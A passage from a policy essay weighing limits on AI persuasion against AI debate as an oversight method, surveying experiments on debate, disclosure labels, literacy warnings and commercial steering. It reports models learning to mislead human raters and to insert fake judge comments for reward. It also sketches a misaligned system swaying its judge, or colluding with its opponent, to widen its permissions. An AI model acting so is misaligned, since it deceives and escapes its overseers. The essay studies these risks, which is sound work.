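| Help the judge received | Accuracy of AI judges | Accuracy of human judges |
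|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive. Each debater drafted up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model, which hadn't read the story either, picked the most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. The same method also made consultants more persuasive, but made their judges less accurate.

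A simple calculation explains why persuasive consultants do harm. A consultant has the wrong answer half the time, so the judge's accuracy is:

½ × (chance of convincing when right) + ½ × (1 − chance of convincing when wrong)

Suppose a consultant argues for the right answer half the time, and convinces the judge 80% of the time when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. The judge is then correct 70% of the time. If practice raises those figures to 95% and 75%, the judge's accuracy falls to 60%. If the consultant always convinces the judge, accuracy is 50%. In debate both sides improve together, so accuracy depends on which side gains more. In these experiments the side with the right answer gained more, perhaps because the story contained more good quotations for it. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, the most common cause was poor arguing by the debater with the right answer.

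In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says the AI judge in the earlier consultancy tests was too easy to fool because it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen and colleagues therefore used a better-calibrated judge and retrained a model to debate instead of only selecting its best drafts. Debate was still the only method in which stronger models significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

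All these judges lacked a text that the debaters had, whereas an engineer looking at the pump software has the whole text and her difficulty is understanding it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024) added tasks closer to hers, including mathematics, coding and logic, and used weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026) point out that the gains were weak or absent when the judge could see all the information. They also note that consultancy looks worse than it should if the consultant must defend an answer it would not have chosen.

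### What happens when nobody argues back

Ordinary training on human approval resembles consultancy, because the model presents its answer and nobody argues against it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models this way on reading questions and programming tasks. The models learned to exploit people's weaknesses and persuade them even when the answer was wrong.

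The researchers also trained models on whether their answers were correct. These models became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and many people said they were unsure. This is a problem for anyone who wants models to be truthful but not persuasive, because if the engineer can't check the software herself, a correct warning doesn't protect patients unless it convinces her.

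### Research in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work tries to repair the theory. The original version assumed that an honest debater could do an impractically large amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which a realistic amount is enough. A harder problem is that Alice may split her case into many steps, one of which is false, so that neither she nor Bob can find the false one. In the example with primes, Bob could always find it by counting. If he can't find it, he knows the conclusion is wrong but can't show the judge why.

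*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debate in which Bob estimates how likely each step of Alice's argument is to be true, so he doesn't have to find the false one. The rules are meant to stop Alice from gaining by hiding the error. This is a mathematical result, and people have yet to judge such debates.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer could use debate to argue that a system is safe. According to Elasky and colleagues, the argument assumes that debate gives a trustworthy training signal, and makes other assumptions, including about hidden errors of the kind just described. Nobody has yet shown that all these assumptions hold for a real system.

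Experiments with people have had modest results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges of debates about COVID-19 were 70.1% accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas consultancy left it at about 50%.

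This is weaker support than it sounds, because the debate group started below 50%, so even random changes of mind would have raised its score, and 57.6% isn't much better than guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. A hospital would struggle to rely on either level of accuracy, though the participants were not experts and each debater had only three turns of up to 100 words.

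Debate helped some AI judges but not others. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Google's small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved AI judges' verdicts in three of five model pairings. It helped when the critic recognised wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

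The most encouraging result concerns training, the original purpose of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to cheat by inserting fake comments from the judge, and 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. The judge gave it rising scores while its answers got worse.

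In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that was rewarded for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Preventing the later fall in accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because on problems without known answers a developer couldn't tell when to stop training. But mathematics has clear right answers, and Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible talk on subjective questions.

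### The argument against suppressing persuasion

The case that oversight needs persuasive models has four premises:

- people will have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check;
- debate is one of the best ways to do it;
- debate works better when the debaters are more persuasive;
- a persuasion limit would make the debaters less persuasive.

AI already writes more code than anyone can read, so few people would dispute that it needs supervision. It is much less certain that debate is among the best methods. Debate usually beats consultancy, but that is a low standard, and developers can also use tests, monitoring and direct checks.

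Evidence linking persuasive skill to accuracy comes mainly from the hidden-story experiments. In those experiments, a debater is more persuasive if the judge picks its answer more often, whichever answer it has to defend. A debater can do this by finding a better quotation, which is a different skill from getting a stranger to donate to charity. But the two skills overlap, because AI also seems to shift people's political opinions largely by supplying relevant information.

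Later evidence is mixed on whether training a critic helps. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* tested whether selecting for arguments that win debates makes answers more accurate. As Kenton and colleagues summarise it, adding a critic helped, but optimising the critic added little. In their own preliminary tests, however, critics that did not learn during training were no better than having no critic. Debate therefore probably needs a critic that can keep up with the model it criticises, but it may not need an exceptionally persuasive one.

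The last premise is true only of some limits, because a developer can restrict what its customers do with a model without changing the debaters it uses in training.

### Whether debate could stay in the laboratory

Supporters of limits can reply that only the developer's staff need persuasive debaters. Irving and colleagues, who originally proposed the method, note that a trained system can give its answer without debating, so a company could train with debate and sell a model that doesn't argue.

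Debate training makes it hard to limit a model's persuasiveness, because the model learns to convince a judge and keeps that skill afterwards. Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both the answerer and the critic. A developer could instead use a separate critic and never release it, which would take about twice the memory, but the answerer would still have learned to convince. Retraining the answerer to be less persuasive before release might also damage the habits it learned through debate, and nobody seems to have tested this.

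Keeping persuasive models in the laboratory also does not protect the staff. A misaligned system could try to persuade the engineer who judges its debates to widen its permissions. Debate offers her some protection, since the opposing system is rewarded for exposing such attempts. That protection fails if both systems have the same goal and find a way to cooperate, or if the first one can communicate with her outside the debate. A developer could reduce the second risk by letting judges read only finished transcripts. In Khan and colleagues' tests, human judges did no better when they could question the debaters, so little accuracy might be lost.

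Some supervision also has to happen after release. The hospital, which is a customer rather than a laboratory, may want a critic to review each software change. An approved-access scheme could allow this, but it would involve the same delays and difficult choices as the schemes for health agencies.

### Proof instead of rhetoric

Another objection is that a judge needs reasons she can check more than a good speaker. Elasky and colleagues describe prover-verifier games, in which developers train a model to write solutions that a small, weak model can evaluate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting an AI's claim only when it passes checks that each have a limited chance of letting a false claim through. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) would have two AI experts look for the truth together instead of defending fixed positions.

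A proof or a decisive test is better than a speech when one exists. If the critic can give a dose setting that makes the pump software fail, the engineer can run it and see. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique of this kind provided most of debate's benefit, and that rebuttals did not measurably improve the judge's accuracy. A model could find faults like these without being good at rhetoric.

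But many decisions can't be proved right. The engineer may have to decide whether the tests cover enough kinds of patient, or whether a small risk is worth a faster response. Somebody has to show her which considerations matter and why, which is difficult without persuasion. Asking for clearer work isn't always enough either. When Kenton and colleagues told their model to set out its solutions in numbered steps, without a critic, its accuracy peaked lower than before and then fell quickly.

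### Judges who reward the wrong things

Debate fails if the judge rewards something other than truth. For example, the judge might reward the number of claims, which is associated with persuasion in conversations even though listeners mostly can't tell which claims are accurate. In early tests by Kenton and colleagues without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every debate. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and wrote in capital letters. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks can also sway judges of AI debates, whichever side uses them.

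An opponent gives the judge only limited help when a debater makes many claims at once. If Alice makes ten claims in 150 words and Bob has the same limit, he has 15 words to answer each. If he explains why one is false, he can't deal with the rest. He would do better to attack the most important claim, but the judge may then count the nine unanswered ones in Alice's favour.

Word limits and checked quotations are the best safeguards so far. A limit of up to 150 words stopped the critic from winning by length, but Kenton and colleagues say it also stops critics from explaining subtle errors properly. They think debaters will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them in some way. This is a reason to limit how models argue within a debate, but not to make them worse at finding and explaining mistakes.

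If debate doesn't work at all, limiting persuasion won't weaken oversight. The poor results with some judges make this a serious possibility. Yet the method has improved, from short debates that didn't help to training that kept a weak judge reliable. If developers could no longer build good debaters, they would lose the chance to find out more. The loss could be temporary, because a company that removes the ability from one model can leave it in the next. In the meantime, though, the company might need a critic for a new system and have none strong enough.

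### Which limits leave debate intact

| Limit | Effect on debate |
|---|---|
| Refusing users' requests, or banning political campaigning | None, if the developer exempts its own debaters |
| Capping the length and speed of messages | Small, and possibly helpful |
| Forbidding false claims | Helps the judge, but conflicts with debates that assign someone the wrong answer |
| Training models not to take sides | Stops debate, unless the developer keeps a separate version |
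| Removing the ability to persuade | Stops debate, or leaves critics too weak to help |

Slowing messages down doesn't affect a judge who reads a transcript, and debates already have word limits. A cap of 50 words per message would be tighter than the limits in most of these experiments, so a developer might need to allow its debaters longer messages.

Debates can be designed to avoid the conflict over false claims. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, one debater always had to defend the wrong answer, which a model trained never to argue for a falsehood might refuse to do. Carro and colleagues had to tell their debaters to stick to their assigned positions, partly because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards agreement. Elasky and colleagues instead let one model propose its own answer and the other decide whether to agree, so both could argue their best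 without saying anything they believed to be false.

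## Narrower measures than suppressing persuasion

The final claim in the case for limits is that no narrower measure would prevent much of the harm while leaving models able to explain, argue and advise. Some possible measures are rules for the model or its developer, which a propagandist can escape by switching to an open model. Others prepare the audience or change how platforms work, so they can help no matter which model the propagandist uses.

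### Telling people what a chatbot is for

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. In the week before the requirement took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether such notices make people harder to persuade. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot used the instructions that had worked best in the earlier British study, which were to persuade with facts.

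One group saw no notice. Another saw the European Commission's "AI generated" badge before the conversation and a banner during it. A third saw the same badge and also read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and hide this aim.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy (points) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 |

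Of the people who saw the label, 98% remembered it afterwards. But nearly everyone in all three groups knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them no new information.

That can't be the whole explanation, because labels also fail when people are unsure who wrote something. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were not told who wrote it. Of those not told, 39% thought a person had written it and 31% thought an AI had.

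The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a plausible range of about 2 points either way. It also had no clear effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when the arguments were labeled as AI-written. But people can rate an argument as weak and still be persuaded by it.

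Intent may matter more than authorship because it affects how strongly the facts support a conclusion. An injury statistic about student athletes is equally informative whether a professor or a machine types it, but ten facts in favour of a policy are much weaker evidence if the writer looked only for favourable ones. Consistent with this, people who knew the chatbot's aim said they argued against it more in their heads and found it more manipulative, though they were no angrier. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about this only after measuring opinions, so they can't show that the extra scepticism caused the smaller shift in opinion.

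Disclosure can also hurt honest persuaders. People who knew the chatbot's aim judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A health office that discloses that it wants parents to vaccinate could meet the same reaction. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling people about the AI's aim did not clearly weaken its corrections. But in health communication, even labeling a chatbot as AI may make it less effective. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that such chatbots work despite people's awareness that they are AI.

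A propagandist with an open model can leave out the disclosure or lie in it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They suggest using the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name their sponsors, as a template. Those rules don't yet cover chatbots. Such rules would help most with parties and companies that have a reputation to lose.

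### Preparing the audience

A general warning about AI persuasion doesn't depend on the persuader's honesty. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested one that takes less than a minute to read. It explains that language models can sound confident when wrong, can be instructed to persuade, and may present only one side of an issue.

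In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both, the warning cut the change in people's opinions by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. The reduction was small in absolute terms, at 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, where the effect of the general warning narrowly missed statistical significance. Telling people which side the AI would take made no clear difference beyond the general warning.

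A school or a social media platform could give this warning, and it should work against open models too. But participants read it just before the conversation, and nobody knows whether it would still protect them a month later. The results have not yet been peer reviewed.

Orchinik and Rand found that people's general trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not a significant change. They did not test whether the warning also made people doubt accurate claims. DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, published in October 2026, gives some reason to worry that it might. They had GPT-4.1 talk to 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception each of them held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed the model to remain truthful and to persuade people of the view most academic economists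 hold.

Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. The strongest version of this message made the correction 28% less effective. Among people who had firmly believed the misconception, the share who abandoned it fell from 34% to 22%. Trust in AI also fell.

An accusation of party bias is more hostile than a lesson about how chatbots work, so 28% may overstate how much helpful persuasion a lesson would prevent. DiGiuseppe and Robison also tried a milder message about biases that AI companies try to fix, and the corrections worked better after that message than after the party warnings. A lesson that prevented 48% of harmful persuasion and 28% of helpful persuasion would pass the test unless V was more than 1.7 times H.

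A lesson in recognising manipulation should probably also teach people to check claims. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which training helped people recognise emotional manipulation. The training helped them tell true from false only when the researchers combined it with a reminder to think about accuracy.

Software could also warn people during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that highlights manipulative wording, names the tactic and explains what the chatbot may be trying to achieve. They tested it with 488 people who asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. People who saw the warnings shifted 78% less towards that aim.

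Everyone in this experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the results can't show how false alarms would affect people's response to honest advice. Suppose 1% of conversations are manipulative, and a tool catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of honest ones. In 10,000 conversations, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. People might then ignore the tool or stop trusting good advice.

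### Caps on length and speed

Limiting AI to a human debater's length and speed reduced its persuasive effect from 14 points to about 10, so a similar rule for all chatbots might prevent about 30% of the persuasion in a typical conversation.

The loss to a tutor would probably be larger. Suppose a physics pupil needs a 300-word worked solution, which she could read in a minute or two. At 50 words every 90 seconds, the tutor would take six messages and nine minutes to give it. Some pupils might benefit from shorter steps and time to think, but even a pupil who only wants a word defined would wait 90 seconds. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the cap reduced the number of checkable claims by about two-thirds. If the tutor's usefulness fell by a roughly similar share, the cap would reduce usefulness far more than persuasion.

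A cap may also do little against people who want others to act rather than agree. In the petition research by Hackenburg and colleagues, the strategies that made people feel they had learned more also changed attitudes more (a correlation of 0.85 in the second experiment), but they did not lead more people to sign the petition (−0.16). Limiting a fraudster to fewer facts may therefore not make it much harder for him to get a bank transfer.

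A lawmaker could spare tutors by capping only unsolicited political messages, but a propagandist with an open model would ignore the cap.

### Not training models to persuade

A rule could forbid developers from rewarding a model for changing people's minds. This would not remove persuasive ability that a model gains from knowing more or writing more clearly. In the earlier British study, training for persuasion made commercial models only a little more persuasive, so the rule's benefit would be modest today, though it might grow if developers put more effort into such training.

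Limiting persuasion also seems to do little harm to AI explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) examined decisions people made with the help of AI predictions. Of 80 people who saw only the predictions, 24 were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people given neutral explanations and smaller among those given explanations designed to be persuasive. This was an exploratory comparison of small groups, but it gives no sign that people need persuasive explanations to decide well.

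Auditors could check compliance by inspecting the data and reward signals a developer uses. That would catch deliberate training, but not an ordinary update that makes a model more persuasive by accident, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o. To catch this, auditors could have people talk to the old and new versions and compare the results. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points, the number of people needed for each version is roughly:

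n = 15.7 × σ² × (1 − R²) / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's ratings, and R² is the share of the variation that their starting opinions explain. With the values Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used to plan their study, σ = 24.5 and R² = 0.45, detecting a rise of 3.5 points, like GPT-4o's, takes about 420 people per version. At £4 per person, the test costs about £3,400, which any large developer can afford. Detecting a 1-point rise takes about 5,200 people per version, so auditors should compare each model with the same older one to catch small rises that may add up over many versions.

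A higher score shouldn't automatically count as a violation. The new version may persuade more because it explains better, and a rule that punished this would discourage good teaching. Auditors would also have to check whether the new version's claims had become less accurate.

Open models would weaken this rule without making it useless. Anyone can train an open model to persuade, but collecting the training conversations takes a lot of work. If developers don't collect them, each attacker has to do it or find someone who has.

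### Holding models to a standard of accuracy

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments weakened its case for conspiracy theories much more than it weakened its corrections of them. Auditors could measure whether a model meets such a standard. Costello and colleagues used an AI with internet access to check the models' claims, and found that 5.9% of the claims in arguments for conspiracy theories were clearly false with the instruction, compared with 22.8% without it.

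An auditor could run a similar test by asking a model to argue for known falsehoods and allowing it to invent evidence. When Costello and colleagues did this, 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. The test therefore clearly distinguishes a model that meets a strict standard from models that don't.

But a model can also mislead with true claims, so counting false ones isn't enough. When the standard GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, people's belief rose by 11.5 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, about as much as it did across all of them. A stricter standard would also cover the overall impression a model gives.

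Someone would then have to decide which conclusions are false. That is easy for the claim that the Earth is flat, but the researchers checked the theories people named in these experiments and found that about 2% were probably true. A model that refused to argue for any conspiracy theory would protect the people behind real conspiracies. On political questions, where both sides can be reasonable, the standard should probably apply only to factual claims.

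The standard protects people who use a commercial model and people whom others try to persuade with one, but it does not bind an attacker who retrains an open model.

### Refusals, verified accounts and hidden advertising

Refusing to argue for extreme acts has almost no downside, but it prevents little harm because most propaganda and fraud involve less extreme subjects. Retraining an open model can also remove the refusals.

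Verifying accounts works even when people use open models to write posts for fake accounts, because a platform can remove those accounts whatever model they use. It places no burden on tutors and their pupils, though it can put people who need anonymity at risk. The case for it is based on how influence operations work rather than on an experiment measuring how much harm it prevents.

Hidden persuasion by shopping assistants and other agents needs a different rule. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an eBook to keep. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored".

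| How people shopped | Share who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

Disclosure barely helped here, and the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. Perhaps shoppers have learned to ignore the word "Sponsored". They also had no opinion to defend, since several novels might suit them equally well. People in the policy experiment, however, could think of reasons against the policy.

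A ban on paid promotion in the chatbot's own words would do more than a label. When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, people chose them about as often as they did with a search engine. A company could still sell the top places in the list, which matters to users of free chatbots because advertising may fund the service. The harm in this experiment was small, since people were about equally willing to give up their book for a dollar however they had shopped. It could be much larger if the agent were choosing a loan or a pension.

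Regulators can't rely on complaints to enforce such a ban, because only about 15% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot hid its aim. An auditor could instead make 100 test purchases from a catalogue in which a fifth of the products are sponsored. An unbiased agent would pick a sponsored product about 20 times, and an agent like the subtle chatbot would do so about 41 times. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The auditor would need the company's advertising contracts to know which products to count.

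Open models matter little here, because the company's influence comes from the people who already use its agent. But the ban wouldn't stop a misaligned agent, because an auditor would find no contract or instruction behind what it does. Monitoring the agent's actions is a better measure against that.

### Choosing between the measures

Measures that work well separately may not be worth combining. Suppose an accuracy standard prevents 62% of misleading persuasion and loses 15% of helpful persuasion, as in the conspiracy experiments. Adding a warning that halves the remaining harm and loses 28% of the remaining value would raise the share of harm prevented (s) to about 0.80 and the share of value lost (c) to about 0.39. The warning would add 0.18 to s and 0.24 to c, so it would be worthwhile only if H were at least 1.3 times V. These figures come from different experiments and may not combine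 this way, but they suggest using warnings where the standard doesn't apply, such as on messages from unknown accounts, rather than on every tutor and health chatbot.

Premise 5 therefore looks false for most mass influence and commercial persuasion, where some narrower measure prevents a comparable share of the harm and has much smaller drawbacks. The premise is harder to reject for long private conversations with an attacker's open model, because the measures that still work there depend on the victim or the platform. But suppressing persuasion in commercial models wouldn't affect those conversations either.

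| Measure | Harm prevented | Value lost | Works against open models? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | Almost none | Little | Only if the persuader complies | Strong: two large experiments found no meaningful effect |
| Disclosure of persuasive aim | About half the effect on policy opinions, little in shopping | Some support for honest campaigns | Only if the persuader complies | Moderate: one large experiment for each setting |
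| Short literacy warning | About half the effect on political opinions | Perhaps up to a quarter of accurate correction | Yes | Moderate: two experiments, lasting effect unknown |
| Warnings during a conversation | Up to 78% of the effect | Unknown, depends on false alarms | Yes, if people use the tool | Weak: one experiment, with only manipulative chatbots |
| Cap on length and speed | About 30% of the effect on opinions | Possibly most of a tutor's usefulness | No | Moderate for the harm, weak for the cost |
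| No training for persuasion | Small today | Very little | Partly, since attackers must do the training | Moderate for the harm, weak for the cost |
| Standard of accuracy | About 60% of misleading persuasion | At most 15% of correction | No, if someone retrains the model | Moderate: experiments on conspiracy theories only |
| Refusal of extreme topics | Small | Almost none | No | Strong that models can refuse, weak on harm |
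| Verified accounts | Many false majorities and invented witnesses | Some anonymity | Yes | Weak: indirect evidence |
| Ban on hidden promotion by agents | Most paid steering of choices | Some advertising income | Rarely matters | Moderate: two experiments on eBooks |
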